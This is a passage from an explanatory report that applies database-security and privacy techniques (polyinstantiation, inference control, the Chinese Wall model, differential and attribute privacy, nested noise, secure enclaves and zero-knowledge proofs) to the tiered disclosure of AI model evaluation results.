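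SeaView, an early research design, made this worse by combining the versions of different columns. Suppose four tiers each have their own version of a test's score and severity rating. SeaView could turn those four genuine rows into 16 (4 × 4), or 64 with a third such column. Jajodia and Sandhu proposed dropping the rule that generated the extra rows.

The US Air Force's Global Decision Support System, which handled airlift missions, took a simpler approach. The companion volume explains that the system stored at most one row per level and assumed that secret data was more reliable than unclassified data. Users with a secret clearance saw one combined record, with secret values wherever they existed. Under this rule, the regulator would see only the 60 for Model X. But if the university had tested the model after the developer improved its safeguards, the 45 would be the more useful score,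 and the regulator would miss it.

A developer can also prevent such collisions by reserving names. If it kept test numbers 1 to 500 for public tests and 501 to 1,000 for regulator tests, the database could reject every public entry numbered above 500, whether or not the number was in use, so a rejection wouldn't reveal whether a regulator test had that number. This hides whether a test exists, but it doesn't help if everyone knows that Model X took the hacking test and only the score is secret.

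### A cover story or the word "restricted"

A cover story is a false value that lower-level users see in place of a secret one. In the companion volume's example, a flight carries alien spacecraft debris, but ground staff without a top-secret clearance see "weather balloon debris" in the cargo field. A blank field might make them curious, especially since they may learn the cargo's size and weight and watch the crew load it.

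At a 1991 workshop, a researcher explained that the Air Force's airlift system had to be able to store different destinations for the same mission, so that one could serve as a cover story (Burns, ed., *Research Directions in Database Security IV*, 1993). Some researchers considered cover stories the only good reason to use polyinstantiation.

Sandhu and Jajodia (1990), in *Restricted Polyinstantiation or How to Close Signaling Channels Without Duplicity*, proposed an honest alternative. For Model X, it would work like this:

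1. An evaluator with regulator clearance logs in at the public level and enters "restricted" as the model's hacking score.
2. The evaluator logs in again at the regulator level and enters 60.
3. If a public user later tries to enter 45, the database rejects it because the field is restricted.

The user learns nothing from the rejection that the word "restricted" had not already revealed. Sandhu and Jajodia acknowledge that the marker reveals that a hidden score exists, but they accept this because a trusted person has to decide to disclose this. A malicious program would have to deceive that person before it could use the marker to send a signal.

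They also warn that someone could misuse the marker. If someone marked every flight's destination "restricted", nobody could fly, so the database must limit who can add or remove the word. An AI developer that could restrict any result it disliked would cause a similar problem for readers of its safety reports.

To compare the two approaches for safety documentation, suppose that ten out of 100 models have crossed the hacking threshold. If the developers of those ten publish a false "below threshold" rating, all 100 models have the same public rating. A reader who knows about this practice still thinks any particular model has a 10% chance of having crossed, so these cover stories keep the secret only by making all 100 ratings worthless to that reader. A reader who doesn't know about the practice is worse off. A bank, for example, might trust a false rating and give a dangerous model access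 to its systems.

If the ten developers write "restricted" instead, readers can trust the other 90 ratings, but they can also tell which ten models are dangerous. As with "neither confirm nor deny", the marker would hide those models only if all 100 developers used it. The public would then lose 90 reassuring ratings, but would know that ratings were being withheld.

A cover story also has to agree with everything else readers can find. If another laboratory tests Model X and gets 60, or the developer lets only vetted security companies use the model's hacking abilities, readers may realise that the reported 45 was false and doubt the developer's other scores. A false score could also break California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Labelling a score "Restricted" is therefore better for a safety report, as long as the developer decides which tests to restrict without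 looking at the results.

The marker is less suitable when the secret is that something exists. In a list of unpatched weaknesses, "restricted" beside Model X would reveal that the model has one. To avoid this, the developer would have to put the word beside every model or leave the list out of the public version. Sandhu and Jajodia themselves advised against offering only the marker in a database, since some users might prefer temporary inconsistencies to the extra work of entering data this way.

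### Searching a database's design for leaks

Readers can also infer a secret by following links between tables. Suppose a regulator-only table shows which weakness each model has, while public release notes list the safeguards the developer added to each model and a public technical page lists the weakness each safeguard addresses. A reader can go from model to safeguard to weakness without opening the regulator's table.

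DISSECT, a prototype from the research institute SRI International, searched for such routes before anyone used the database. It worked from the design, meaning the tables, their columns, their labels and the links between them. Ashby and colleagues describe a process that comes down to four steps:

1. The tool finds two tables with a secret link between them and looks for another route that uses only less secret links.
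2. The designer decides whether that route reveals the same relationship as the secret link.
3. The designer sets a cost for hiding each part of the route.
4. The tool raises labels to close the chosen routes at the lowest total cost.

DISSECT could also warn about columns that contained the same type of information, even if no formal link connected them. For example, if public release notes and an anonymised list of weaknesses both had dates, a reader might match the rows by date. Such a match can be harmless, so the designer has to check it.

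The lowest-penalty way to close one route isn't always part of the lowest-penalty way to close them all. In an invented example, hiding the link between models and safeguards carries a penalty of 5, because customers need the release notes, while hiding the link between safeguards and weaknesses carries a penalty of 2. If this were the only route to close, the tool would hide the second link.

A second route could run from the model to a safeguard, from the safeguard to the team that built it, and from the team to the weakness that team studies. Hiding either of the last two links would cost 4. Closing the two routes separately would cost 2 + 4 = 6, but hiding the link between models and safeguards would close both for 5.

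The number of possible choices grows quickly with the number of links. With 30 links, a program that tried every combination would have more than a billion to check. Ashby and colleagues cite a proof that a related problem, labelling data so that as much as possible stays available to lower-level users, is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every large case. Programs can still solve many ordinary cases, or find a good answer that may not be the best one.

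Raising labels also takes information away from people who need it. In the example, customers could no longer check which safeguards their model had. Raising a label achieves nothing when the information is already public or a law requires its release. A new label can also create another leak, for example when readers notice that part of the release notes is missing.

These tools could find only certain kinds of leak. DISSECT used limited outside information, and neither of its two types of route involved arithmetic, so it would not have detected that Model X's average reveals the missing score. Merlin, a similar prototype from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, was recognised by its developers to miss some genuine inferences.

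Garvey, Lunt and Stickel, in the collection edited by Burns, suggested estimating how difficult an inference would be by giving a difficulty score to each step of reasoning and each fact the reader would have to assume. An inference with a high enough total score might be an acceptable risk. To infer Model X's average, the reader has to assume that all four tests count equally, so the score would depend on how likely readers are to know this. Such estimates go out of date. An inference that takes twenty tedious steps might have seemed safe in 1991, but an AI agent can now try it for a few dollars.

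### Checking each question against earlier answers

An inference controller checks questions as users ask them. Bhavani Thuraisingham and her colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, worked on prototypes that added such a controller to a database. Ashby and colleagues explain that the controller used the rules about what to protect, the data it had already released and a stored collection of outside knowledge. It then changed the question or removed part of the answer.

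Suppose a user has already received Model X's average of 70 and its coding and science scores. If the user asks for the mathematics score, the controller withholds it, because the user could use it to calculate the hacking score. Another user who had never seen the average could safely receive all three public scores. The controller can therefore release more than a fixed document could include, as long as it tracks what each person has seen.

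The controller must also consider how a question uses secret data. If a public user asks for the names of all models with a hacking score above 50, the answer, "Model X", contains only a public name but reveals that the secret score is above 50. Jajodia gives a similar example in the Burns collection, where a question about employees' names depends on secret information about their projects. He suggests rewriting the question to use only data the user may see, or refusing to run it. The rewritten search for models would return no names, as if the regulator's row didn't exist.

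The controller's rules may themselves need labels, because users may be able to learn them by watching how the controller behaves. Participants at the 1991 workshop discussed a hypothetical rule that labelled all flights to Baghdad top secret. A low-level user could discover the rule by noticing which entries the database accepted. If a database rejected public entries for hacking scores above 50, an employee could find the threshold by typing in made-up scores until it refused one.

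Ashby and colleagues say that keeping a history of every question may be too cumbersome for practical use, detects only some types of inference, and requires deciding how long to keep the records. If the developer deletes them after a year, a user can get the average now, wait until that record is deleted, and then get the mathematics score.

Users can also defeat the controller by pooling their answers, as the two auditors did with Model X's average and its three public scores. Neither user's history would show a problem on its own.

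A developer could prevent this by keeping one history for everyone. But if any user had received the average, nobody could receive all three scores. The first few people to ask questions would determine what everyone else could learn, and a competitor could deliberately use up the safe answers. The controller would also lose its main advantage, the ability to give different answers to people who know different things.

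### When the whole list is the secret

Sometimes the problem is the size of a collection. In Ashby and colleagues' example of a communications network, a report of one broken circuit is harmless, but a list of all the broken circuits could show an attacker which remaining connection to cut. Similarly, a list of every unpatched weakness in Model X might be dangerous because it could show an attacker which ones to combine.

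Data association, where the secret is the connection between different items, is easier to control than cardinal aggregation, which involves many items of the same kind. Suppose a developer will publish the names of its models and an anonymised list of test results, but not which result belongs to which model. It can keep the key that matches them in a separate table with a higher classification label. The database will then protect the key, although readers may still be able to identify a model from its results.

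Cardinal aggregation has no such neat solution, because someone has to decide how many items are too many. Victoria Ashby examined US classification guides and found that the rules for some Army systems classified more than five records as secret but left five or fewer unclassified, according to the workshop summary in Burns. Any sum or average over more than five records was also secret.

Some workshop participants objected that the secret was probably what a reader could infer from the records, not the records themselves. Five records about the most important units could reveal more than fifty about minor ones. Ashby and colleagues likewise say that an organisation needs to understand what it is protecting before it makes a rule about collections.

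US rules on classification by compilation require this kind of explanation. President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items only if together they reveal a connection that qualifies for classification and that the separate items do not reveal. An AI developer following the same principle could withhold its full list of weaknesses only if it could explain what attack the list would make possible, not just because the list was long.

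One way to enforce a size limit is to divide the data. Ashby and colleagues describe 1,000 items split into ten blocks of 100, where a collection of more than 300 items is sensitive. Each user may open up to three blocks. This can stop people from seeing items they need for their work, and it doesn't prevent collusion. Two users who each open three blocks, with none in common, would have 600 items between them, and four users could collect all 1,000.

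Motro, Marks and Jajodia proposed tracking which records each user had seen. If the limit were five weaknesses, a user who asked for numbers 1 to 4 and then 3 to 5 would just reach it, because the method would count numbers 3 and 4 only once. It also recognised different descriptions of the same records. If every weakness found in March was biological, a limit on biological weaknesses would also apply to a search for those found in March. The published method covered only single tables and simple searches.

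Another option is to keep the whole collection secret and release items one at a time after a review, as a telephone operator might give a caller one number without handing over the directory. A vetted researcher could ask a developer about a particular weakness and explain why they needed to know. The reviewer could notice if someone was trying to collect the whole list, but could not review thousands of requests.

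### The Chinese Wall model

An evaluator who tests models for competing developers may learn secrets that would help one client against another. Brewer and Nash addressed this kind of conflict in 1989 with the Chinese Wall model. In their example, quoted by Ashby and colleagues, a market analyst with inside knowledge of one company may not advise its competitor, but may still advise companies in unrelated industries and use general market information.

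Suppose developers A, B and C compete with one another, as do chip makers D and E. At first, an evaluator may open any company's files. If she opens A's, she can no longer open B's or C's, but she can still choose between D's and E's. If she then opens D's, she can no longer open E's. This rule depends on what she has already read, whereas the labels in the earlier examples do not change with what a reader has seen.

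Brewer and Nash also restricted writing, because information could otherwise travel through a shared client. One evaluator might read A's secrets and record them in D's file, where a colleague working for B and D could read them. Their model therefore stops anyone who can read one company's confidential information from writing in another company's file.

Ashby and colleagues point out that the model differs from a limit on aggregation. The concern is that one person would know both A's and B's secrets, which need not become more sensitive when combined.

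For AI evaluation, a wall around each organisation could be too strict. Only a few groups have the skills and access to test leading models, and METR worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. If METR could take only one client in the industry, it couldn't compare safeguards across companies. Walls between its staff would be more practical, with different people examining each company, but whoever wrote a comparison would need an exemption to see both sets of results. A regulator responsible for every developer would need the same exemption.

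The wall also cannot stop people from sharing what they remember. If an evaluator leaves A and joins B, the computer can keep her out of A's files, but only her contract and her honesty stop her from telling B what she learned at A.

### Use in practice and after publication

By 1996, companies were selling databases with polyinstantiation, which allows a separate version of a row at each level. The companion volume reports that customers couldn't switch this off in Informix's and Sybase's products. Neither company provided tools for removing unwanted duplicates. In one of its two modes, Trusted Oracle let customers choose whether each table allowed multiple versions of a row. If they allowed only one, a rejected entry could reveal a secret.

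Methods for finding inferences were less advanced. DISSECT, Merlin and MITRE's controller were prototypes. Ashby and colleagues described what these prototypes could detect, but gave no figures for how many leaks such tools prevented in real use. They concluded that no multilevel database then available could solve the inference problem.

They were more positive about the US Census Bureau, which made a separate public copy of some of its data with names and exact addresses removed. This is closer to how a developer publishes a system card, because everyone receives the same fixed copy and the publisher has to remove sensitive information beforehand.

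Once a document is public, a controller can no longer track what each reader has learned. Anyone can download a system card without an account, copy it and combine it with other documents. Limits on the number of records a reader can retrieve fail for the same reason. The Chinese Wall policy can still protect a developer's confidential files, but not anything an evaluator has published.

Polyinstantiation works for documents only while readers can't compare the versions. If a developer gives the public one version of a report and experts another, a single leaked copy of the expert version makes a cover story in the public one easy to spot. Marking the score "restricted" in the public version holds up better after a leak, because a reader who finds the expert version learns the score but finds no false statement in the public version.

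Searching for linked documents before each release is still useful, but earlier publications limit what the developer can do about the links it finds. In the example with two routes to Model X's weakness, the lowest-cost solution was to hide the link between models and safeguards, at a cost of 5. If the release notes are already public, the developer can no longer hide that link and has to close the routes separately, at a cost of 6. If the page linking safeguards to weaknesses is also public, the developer can no longer close the first route by withholding anything.

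## Can noise, ranges or sealed computation limit what the tiers reveal together?

Before publishing evaluation results, a developer can hide extra results, replace scores with ranges or add random errors. It can also let an outsider test a model inside sealed hardware, or check a mathematical proof of the result, without seeing the model. Most of these methods come from work on census tables, personal records and cryptography, so this section again applies them to AI disclosure by analogy. Examples without a named source are invented.

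### Hiding more of the table

Hiding one result in a table does little to conceal it if the table also has totals. Suppose a benchmark counts unsafe responses from three models, and the publisher wants to hide Model X's nine hacking failures.

| | Hacking | Biology | Chemistry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 9 | 4 | 7 | 20 |
| Model Y | 3 | 6 | 5 | 14 |
| Model Z | 8 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 18 | 50 |

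If the publisher hides only that cell, a reader can subtract along the row: 20 − 4 − 7 = 9. If the publisher also hides Model X's biology result, the reader can subtract down the hacking column: 20 − 3 − 8 = 9. The publisher has to hide at least four cells that form a rectangle, such as the hacking and biology results of Models X and Y. Statisticians call hiding the extra cells complementary suppression.

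Let h be Model X's hacking count. The totals give the other three hidden cells as 13 − h, 12 − h and h − 3. None can be negative, so h is between 3 and 12. Hiding Model Z's results instead of Model Y's would put h between 7 and 13. If the threshold for danger were five hacking failures, hiding Model Z's results would reveal that Model X had reached that threshold, but hiding Model Y's would not.

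The four hidden cells depend on a single unknown number, so anyone who learns one of them can work out the rest. Model Y's developer knows that its own model had three hacking failures and can calculate that Model X had 12 − 3 = 9. If the publisher also hid Model Z's hacking and biology results, that developer could only narrow Model X's count to between 7 and 13, but the publisher would have removed six of the nine results to protect one.

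### Ranges that overlap

A range can also shrink when readers compare documents. Suppose that one document puts Model X's fourth score, which is really 60, between 50 and 74. Another document uses different bands and puts it between 40 and 64. The score has to lie in both ranges, so

highest lower limit ≤ score ≤ lowest upper limit,

which gives 50 to 64. If a blog post adds that Model X beat an older model with a published score of 57, the range shrinks to 58 to 64. Three vague statements have reduced 25 possible scores to seven.

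The developer could avoid the first of these losses by using the same boundaries everywhere. To show experts more detail than the public, the developer can split each public range into smaller ones without moving the outer boundaries. Experts then learn nothing more by comparing their version with the public one. In the EU's documentation form, for example, national authorities and downstream providers receive the same ranges for the number of parameters.

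Consistent range boundaries don't help when a score crosses a boundary. If an update raises Model X's score by exactly two points, and its range changes from "50 to 74" to "75 to 100", the old score must have been 73 or 74.

Ranges also need different boundaries for different secrets. If the danger threshold is 50, a range of 50 to 74 hides the exact score but reveals that the model crossed the threshold. A range of 40 to 64 would hide both, but readers would learn little about whether the model was dangerous.

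### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, adds random errors to published statistics and limits how much any single record can affect them. Koufogiannis, Han and Pappas (2015), in *Gradual Release of Sensitive Data under Differential Privacy*, write the definition as

P(Q(u) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(Q(u′) ∈ S).

Here u and u′ are two versions of the data that differ in a way the publisher wants to hide, usually in one record. Q is the method for producing the published answer, and S is any set of possible answers. The inequality must hold for every such pair and every S. A smaller ε gives more privacy and less accuracy.

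Suppose the secret data are Model X's results on 1,000 private questions, each marked right or wrong. Changing one result changes the score by 0.1 percentage points. The usual method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 0.1 ÷ ε. If ε is 0.5, the scale is 0.2 points, and the published score is within about 0.6 points of the true score 95% of the time.

The individual results have much stronger protection. If a reader knows the other 999 results and thinks there is a 50% chance that Model X got question 417 right, the published score can multiply the odds by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, which raises that chance to no more than about 62%.

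The guarantee holds under any later calculation on the published number, but further releases weaken it. Under the composition rule, two releases with limits of ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined limit of ε₁ + ε₂. If a leaderboard published 100 scores on the same questions and kept the total at 0.5, each score would get only 0.005. The scale of the error would rise from 0.2 to 20 points, making the scores almost useless. Koufogiannis and colleagues note that the simple sum can greatly overstate the real loss of privacy, so more careful accounting can give a lower total. The Ladder, the leaderboard rule that shows only large improvements, is another way to limit the effect of repeated releases.

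### Protecting the wrong thing

Differential privacy hides individual answers, but the secret in most withheld evaluation results is the overall score. If the questions in the example above test hacking, Model X's overall score needs to stay secret. Readers know that score to within about half a point, even though they can hardly tell whether the model got question 417 right.

This is how the method is supposed to work. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings point out in *Attribute Privacy* (2020) that the method's designers wanted researchers to learn general facts about a dataset without exposing the people in it. A study of smoking can show that smokers are more likely to get lung disease, and readers can apply that finding to a smoker they know. Similarly, if a model gets 90% of a test right, readers will guess that it got any particular question right.

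A developer could treat the whole score as one record, but then the noise would have to hide a possible change of 100 points instead of 0.1. With ε at 0.5, the scale of the noise would be 200 points on a 100-point test.

Protection also weakens for groups of related questions. If ten questions are versions of the same hacking task, the limit for the group is ten times ε. At 0.5 per question, the group's limit is 5, which allows a reader's odds to change by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148. The reader could then become almost certain whether the model can do the task.

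### Attribute privacy

Zhang and colleagues proposed attribute privacy to protect facts about a whole dataset. One version protects a property of a particular dataset, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have a disease, even if everyone knows how common the disease is in general. Another protects a property of the population the data came from, such as the demographics of the customers a company targets.

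The publisher first lists the facts to hide, the pairs of facts that readers must not be able to tell apart, and the distributions that might have produced the data. For every such pair, a and b, and every distribution θ, the published answer M must satisfy

P(M ∈ T | a, θ) ≤ e^ε × P(M ∈ T | b, θ) + δ,

where T is any set of possible answers and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. The fact to hide could be an overall score, which ordinary differential privacy would preserve.

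In their main example, a school wants to publish its students' average weight without revealing their average exam score or family income. Leaving those columns out isn't enough, because they may correlate with weight. The method therefore adds more noise when the published number is more closely related to the secret. If everything follows bell curves, the variance of the noise is

(cΔ ÷ ε)² − V, where c = √(2 ln(1.25 ÷ δ)).

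Δ is how much the expected published number changes between the two secrets. V is how much the published number would vary anyway for a given secret, and this variation already hides part of the connection. If the result is zero or negative, no added noise is necessary.

This formula can be applied to the earlier problem of guessing a hazard score from a public one. Suppose Model X is a random draw from a population in which both scores have a standard deviation of 15. The developer wants to publish a coding score without letting readers distinguish a hacking score of 60 from one of 40. With ε at 1 and δ at 0.05, the necessary noise is:

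| Correlation between the tests | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | None |
| 0.3 | 5 points |
| 0.62 | 29 points |
| 0.9 | 45 points |

Attribute privacy can therefore protect a hacking score with little noise only when the published scores predict it weakly. At a correlation of 0.9, the developer would do better to withhold the coding score. The table also assumes that readers see only one public score. Readers who saw ten could predict the hacking score more accurately, so the developer would have to calculate the noise for all ten together.

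### What attribute privacy assumes

The guarantee depends on the publisher's assumptions about the data. Zhang and colleagues assume that the records are independent draws from one distribution and that the publisher's list of possible distributions includes the true one. AI models fit the first assumption poorly because developers often build several from the same base or train one on another's answers.

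The method in the table also requires the published number to follow a bell curve once the secret is known. Distributions that are close to a bell curve also work, but the guarantee is weaker. A second method protects properties of the population, but it needs a Bayesian network, which is a map of which attributes depend on which. A third method needs neither the bell curve nor the network, but it may take too many calculations to be practical.

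Zhang and colleagues use a dataset of four people, each with two yes-or-no attributes, to show how much the required noise depends on assumptions about the data. The publisher wants to release the total for one attribute and hide the total for the other. If the chance of a "yes" on the public attribute is between 40% and 60%, whatever the person's secret attribute is, the noise needs a scale of 1 ÷ ε. If the chance could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, the scale is 2 ÷ ε. If it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, the scale is 4 ÷ ε, the same as under differential privacy for the whole group. A publisher who wrongly assumed the narrowest range would add too little noise while believing the secret was safe.

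Differential privacy doesn't require such a guess about how the data arose. Attribute privacy does, but it lets the data holder choose what to hide. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) considers the same trade-off for online advertising. It argues that any useful advertising system will reveal something new about its audiences, and that existing definitions of privacy give little control over what that is. A developer faces the same trade-off with a system card, which has to reveal something about the model to be useful.

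### Adding noise for several tiers

A developer might give experts a score with a small random error and the public the same score with a larger one. If it draws the two errors independently, someone with both versions can get a better estimate than either provides. With variances of 4 and 9, the best combination gives the more accurate version a weight of 9/13 and the other 4/13. Its error has a variance of

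1 ÷ (1/4 + 1/9) = 36/13 ≈ 2.8.

For example, if the true score is 60, experts see 61 and the public sees 56, the combined estimate is about 59.5.

More copies make this worse. If a developer gave 100 auditors separate copies, each with an independent error of variance 9, the auditors could average their copies and reduce the variance to 0.09, which would cut the typical error from 3 points to 0.3.

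Using the same error for everyone and multiplying it by 1.5 for the public would be worse still. If the experts' error were +2 and the public's +3, the experts would see 62 and the public 63. Someone who knew the method and both scores could recover the true score exactly by calculating 3 × 62 − 2 × 63 = 60.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Enabling Multi-level Trust in Privacy Preserving Data Mining*, showed how to prevent this. The developer first makes the experts' version, with an error of variance 4, then adds an independent error of variance 5 to it to make the public version. The public version's error still has a variance of 9, but because that version is just the experts' version with more error added, combining the two cannot reduce the variance below 4.

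In one example, Alice and Bob receive copies of the same data with different amounts of noise. Both also know the data's average and spread, which helps them filter out some of the noise. Alice's average squared error is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.8. If the noise in the two copies is independent, they can pool their copies and reduce the error to about 0.44. If the noise is nested, meaning Bob's copy is Alice's with more noise added, pooling leaves the error at 0.5.

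Li and colleagues extend this to any number of tiers, including ones the developer adds later. Their proofs cover only attackers who combine copies with linear formulas, such as weighted averages. But an attacker with a more complicated formula would gain nothing from the blurrier copy either, because all its information about the true score comes from the sharper one.

### Releasing a more precise version later

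A developer may also want to publish a rough score now and a more accurate one later, perhaps after fixing a weakness. Under the composition rule, the first release uses up part of the privacy limit. If the first release had an ε of 1 and the developer now allows 1.1 in total, a separate second release would get only 0.1, making it ten times as noisy as the first.

Koufogiannis and colleagues avoid this waste by making the error in the second release depend on the error in the first. Together, the two releases reveal no more than the second one's limit allows, and the second is as accurate as it would be without the first. For some kinds of data, a developer could therefore start cautiously without making later releases less useful.

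If their method is used on a single number and ε rises from 1 to 2, there is a 25% chance that the new release is identical to the old one. Otherwise, the new error is usually smaller. Overall, the variance of the error falls from 2 to 0.5, in whatever units the developer chose for the score. The proof covers Laplace errors, and Koufogiannis and colleagues conjecture that similar methods exist for other kinds of error.

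Someone who has the more precise version can also make the rougher one from it, without seeing the original data. A regulator could therefore prepare a public version from its own noisy copy, without asking the developer for the true score. But nobody can make an existing release more private, because readers already have it.

Nested noise limits only what readers gain by comparing the noisy versions, so it would not stop them from finding Model X's missing score by subtraction.

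Noise can also mislead honest readers. If a model's true score is 52, the danger threshold is 50 and the noise added to the public score has a standard deviation of 3, there is about a 25% chance that the published score falls below the threshold. A developer could also redraw the noise until the score was flattering. Readers could not detect this from the published number, so someone outside the company would have to check the random draw.

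### Secrets on both sides of an evaluation

Noise and ranges protect results after a test, but the test can also expose secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that most proposals for outside testing protect the developer's secrets but neglect the evaluator's. They define a mutual privacy problem as one where each side needs information that the other wants to keep private.

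Developers want to protect their models' weights (the learned numbers that make them work), designs, training methods and safeguards. Evaluators want to protect their questions, methods and scoring rules. A developer could train on the questions, and those about national security may be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues say the ARC-AGI benchmark's organisers tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set, not the fully private one, because of the risk of exposing test questions.

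Checking whether a model has already seen a private test means comparing the evaluator's questions with the developer's private training data. GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in a specialised graphics language, but Bucknall and colleagues note that its training data may have included many such drawings of animals. Either the evaluator has to see the data or the developer has to see the questions, unless they can compare the two without revealing them to each other.

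Evaluators also need to know that they are testing the model the public will use. A developer could submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more capable one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design.

Some secrets on these lists don't deserve protection. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may hide its training data to avoid copyright claims or to conceal that it mishandled personal information. A method that protects both sides' secrets equally well could make such misconduct harder to find.

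### Secure enclaves and attested audits

A secure enclave is protected hardware that hides its contents even from the computer's owner. In an attested audit, it runs an agreed test and signs a record of what it did:

1. The developer and evaluator agree on a testing program and what it may output.
2. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the program, called an attestation. Both sides check that it matches the program they agreed on.
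3. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the agreed output, along with a signature that ties it to that program, model and set of questions.

The enclave hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. It could also compare a test with training data and output only the number of matches. Random noise could be added to a score inside the enclave, so that the developer couldn't keep trying until it got a score it liked.

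The two sides still have to trust the hardware maker and check that the program doesn't leak. An attestation identifies the program that ran but doesn't show whether it was a good test. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reported in January 2026 that enclaves still required all parties to be online at the same time. According to the paper, enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs would need to become more efficient for large computations, and easier to operate, before anyone could rely on them at scale.

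### Zero-knowledge proofs of results

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its model's weights, then prove that the model with that fingerprint got a particular score on a public test. Readers could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting special hardware.

The proof can also cover a threshold instead of a score. In *ZKP-FedEval*, Commey, Appiah and colleagues (2025) designed a system for groups that train a model together without sharing their data. Each participant proves that the model's error on the participant's data is below a set limit, but doesn't reveal the error. They tested it on two small neural networks, one that reads handwritten digits and one that recognises physical activities. An AI developer would want to prove that a hazard score is below a limit, but its models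 are vastly larger.

Other researchers have worked on larger models. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists earlier proofs of accuracy for decision trees and image-recognition networks, as well as zkGPT, a 2025 system for language models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents ZK-DeepSeek, which proves that a large language model produced a particular output.

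Much of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Checking every step of multiplying an a × n table by an n × b table takes about a × n × b multiplications. With ZK-DeepSeek's method, the number of checks grows with a × n + n × b. For 1,000 tokens and a 4,096 × 4,096 table of weights, that would be about 21 million checks, ignoring constant factors, instead of 17 billion multiplications.

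ZK-DeepSeek's proofs are also the same size for any model, so they are easy to send and store. But a short proof can still take a lot of computing to produce, and the developer has to do that work for every answer. A test with 1,000 questions and 500 tokens per answer would require proofs covering half a million tokens. If people or another model graded the answers, the proof would have to cover the grading too, or readers would have to trust the grading.

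The method converts all of the model's parameters to whole numbers, so a regulator would need to check that the developer sells that version. If the developer attached a proof to each answer it gave customers, the customers could check that the answer came from the tested model. This would address Bucknall and colleagues' concern about swapped versions.

### What the output still reveals

Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs hide a calculation's inputs and steps, but not what its result implies. Li and colleagues state this limit for secure multiparty computation, a related method in which several parties calculate something together from their private data. The parties learn only what they can infer from their own data and the result.

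For Model X, the leak comes entirely from that exception. An enclave could calculate the average of 70 without exposing any of the four scores, but once the developer publishes that average and three of the scores, readers can still find the fourth by subtraction. A proof that the average is correct would make their result more reliable.

Threshold proofs can leak a score if outsiders choose the thresholds. A reader could ask whether Model X scored at least 50, then at least 75 or 25, and keep halving the remaining range. Seven answers would reveal any whole-number score from 0 to 100. The developer should therefore fix one threshold before the test and refuse to provide proofs for any other threshold.

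The comparison with training data has a similar weakness. The number of matches in a 1,000-question test reveals little about the data. But an evaluator who could submit one passage at a time would learn whether each was in the data, and could gradually identify the developer's sources. The enclave would have to require a minimum number of questions and limit how often evaluators could repeat the comparison with small changes.

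### Choosing a defence

The right method depends on the secret, and each one takes something from readers who have no wish to uncover it.

| Method | What it can protect | What can still get out | What honest readers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary suppression | A few results in a table | All the hidden cells in a rectangle, if a reader learns one | Harmless results |
| Ranges | Exact scores, sizes and amounts | A threshold result, if the boundary is at the threshold | Small differences and gradual changes |
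| Differential privacy | Results on single test questions | The overall score | Accuracy, especially after many releases |
| Attribute privacy | An overall score related to published ones | The score, if the assumptions are wrong | Most of the accuracy, if the scores are closely related |
| Nested noise | The extra precision of a higher tier | The more precise version, if someone leaks it | Accuracy in the public version |
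| Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs | Weights, private questions and training data | Anything the output implies | The chance to inspect the evidence |

For commercial facts such as a model's size, ranges usually sacrifice the least usefulness, because most readers don't need the exact number. For private test questions, an enclave protects their text during the test, and differential privacy or the Ladder can limit what repeated scores reveal about the answers.

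To keep hazardous details secret, such as a working method for getting past safeguards, a developer can run the method against its model inside an enclave and publish only how often it worked, as long as that number isn't dangerous too. It can't add a small random error to the method, as it could to a score.

The overall result is the hardest to keep secret, because it is often what the public most needs to know. To hide whether Model X crossed a danger threshold, a developer has to blur or withhold every number that would reveal the answer. If the developer decides to disclose the answer, a proof can make the claim more credible without exposing the exact score.

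Sealed tests also make mistakes harder to find. MLCommons' automated judge gave some wrong verdicts, and an enclave would have signed those along with the correct ones. A sealed test therefore still needs at least one reviewer with access to the responses to read a sample of them.
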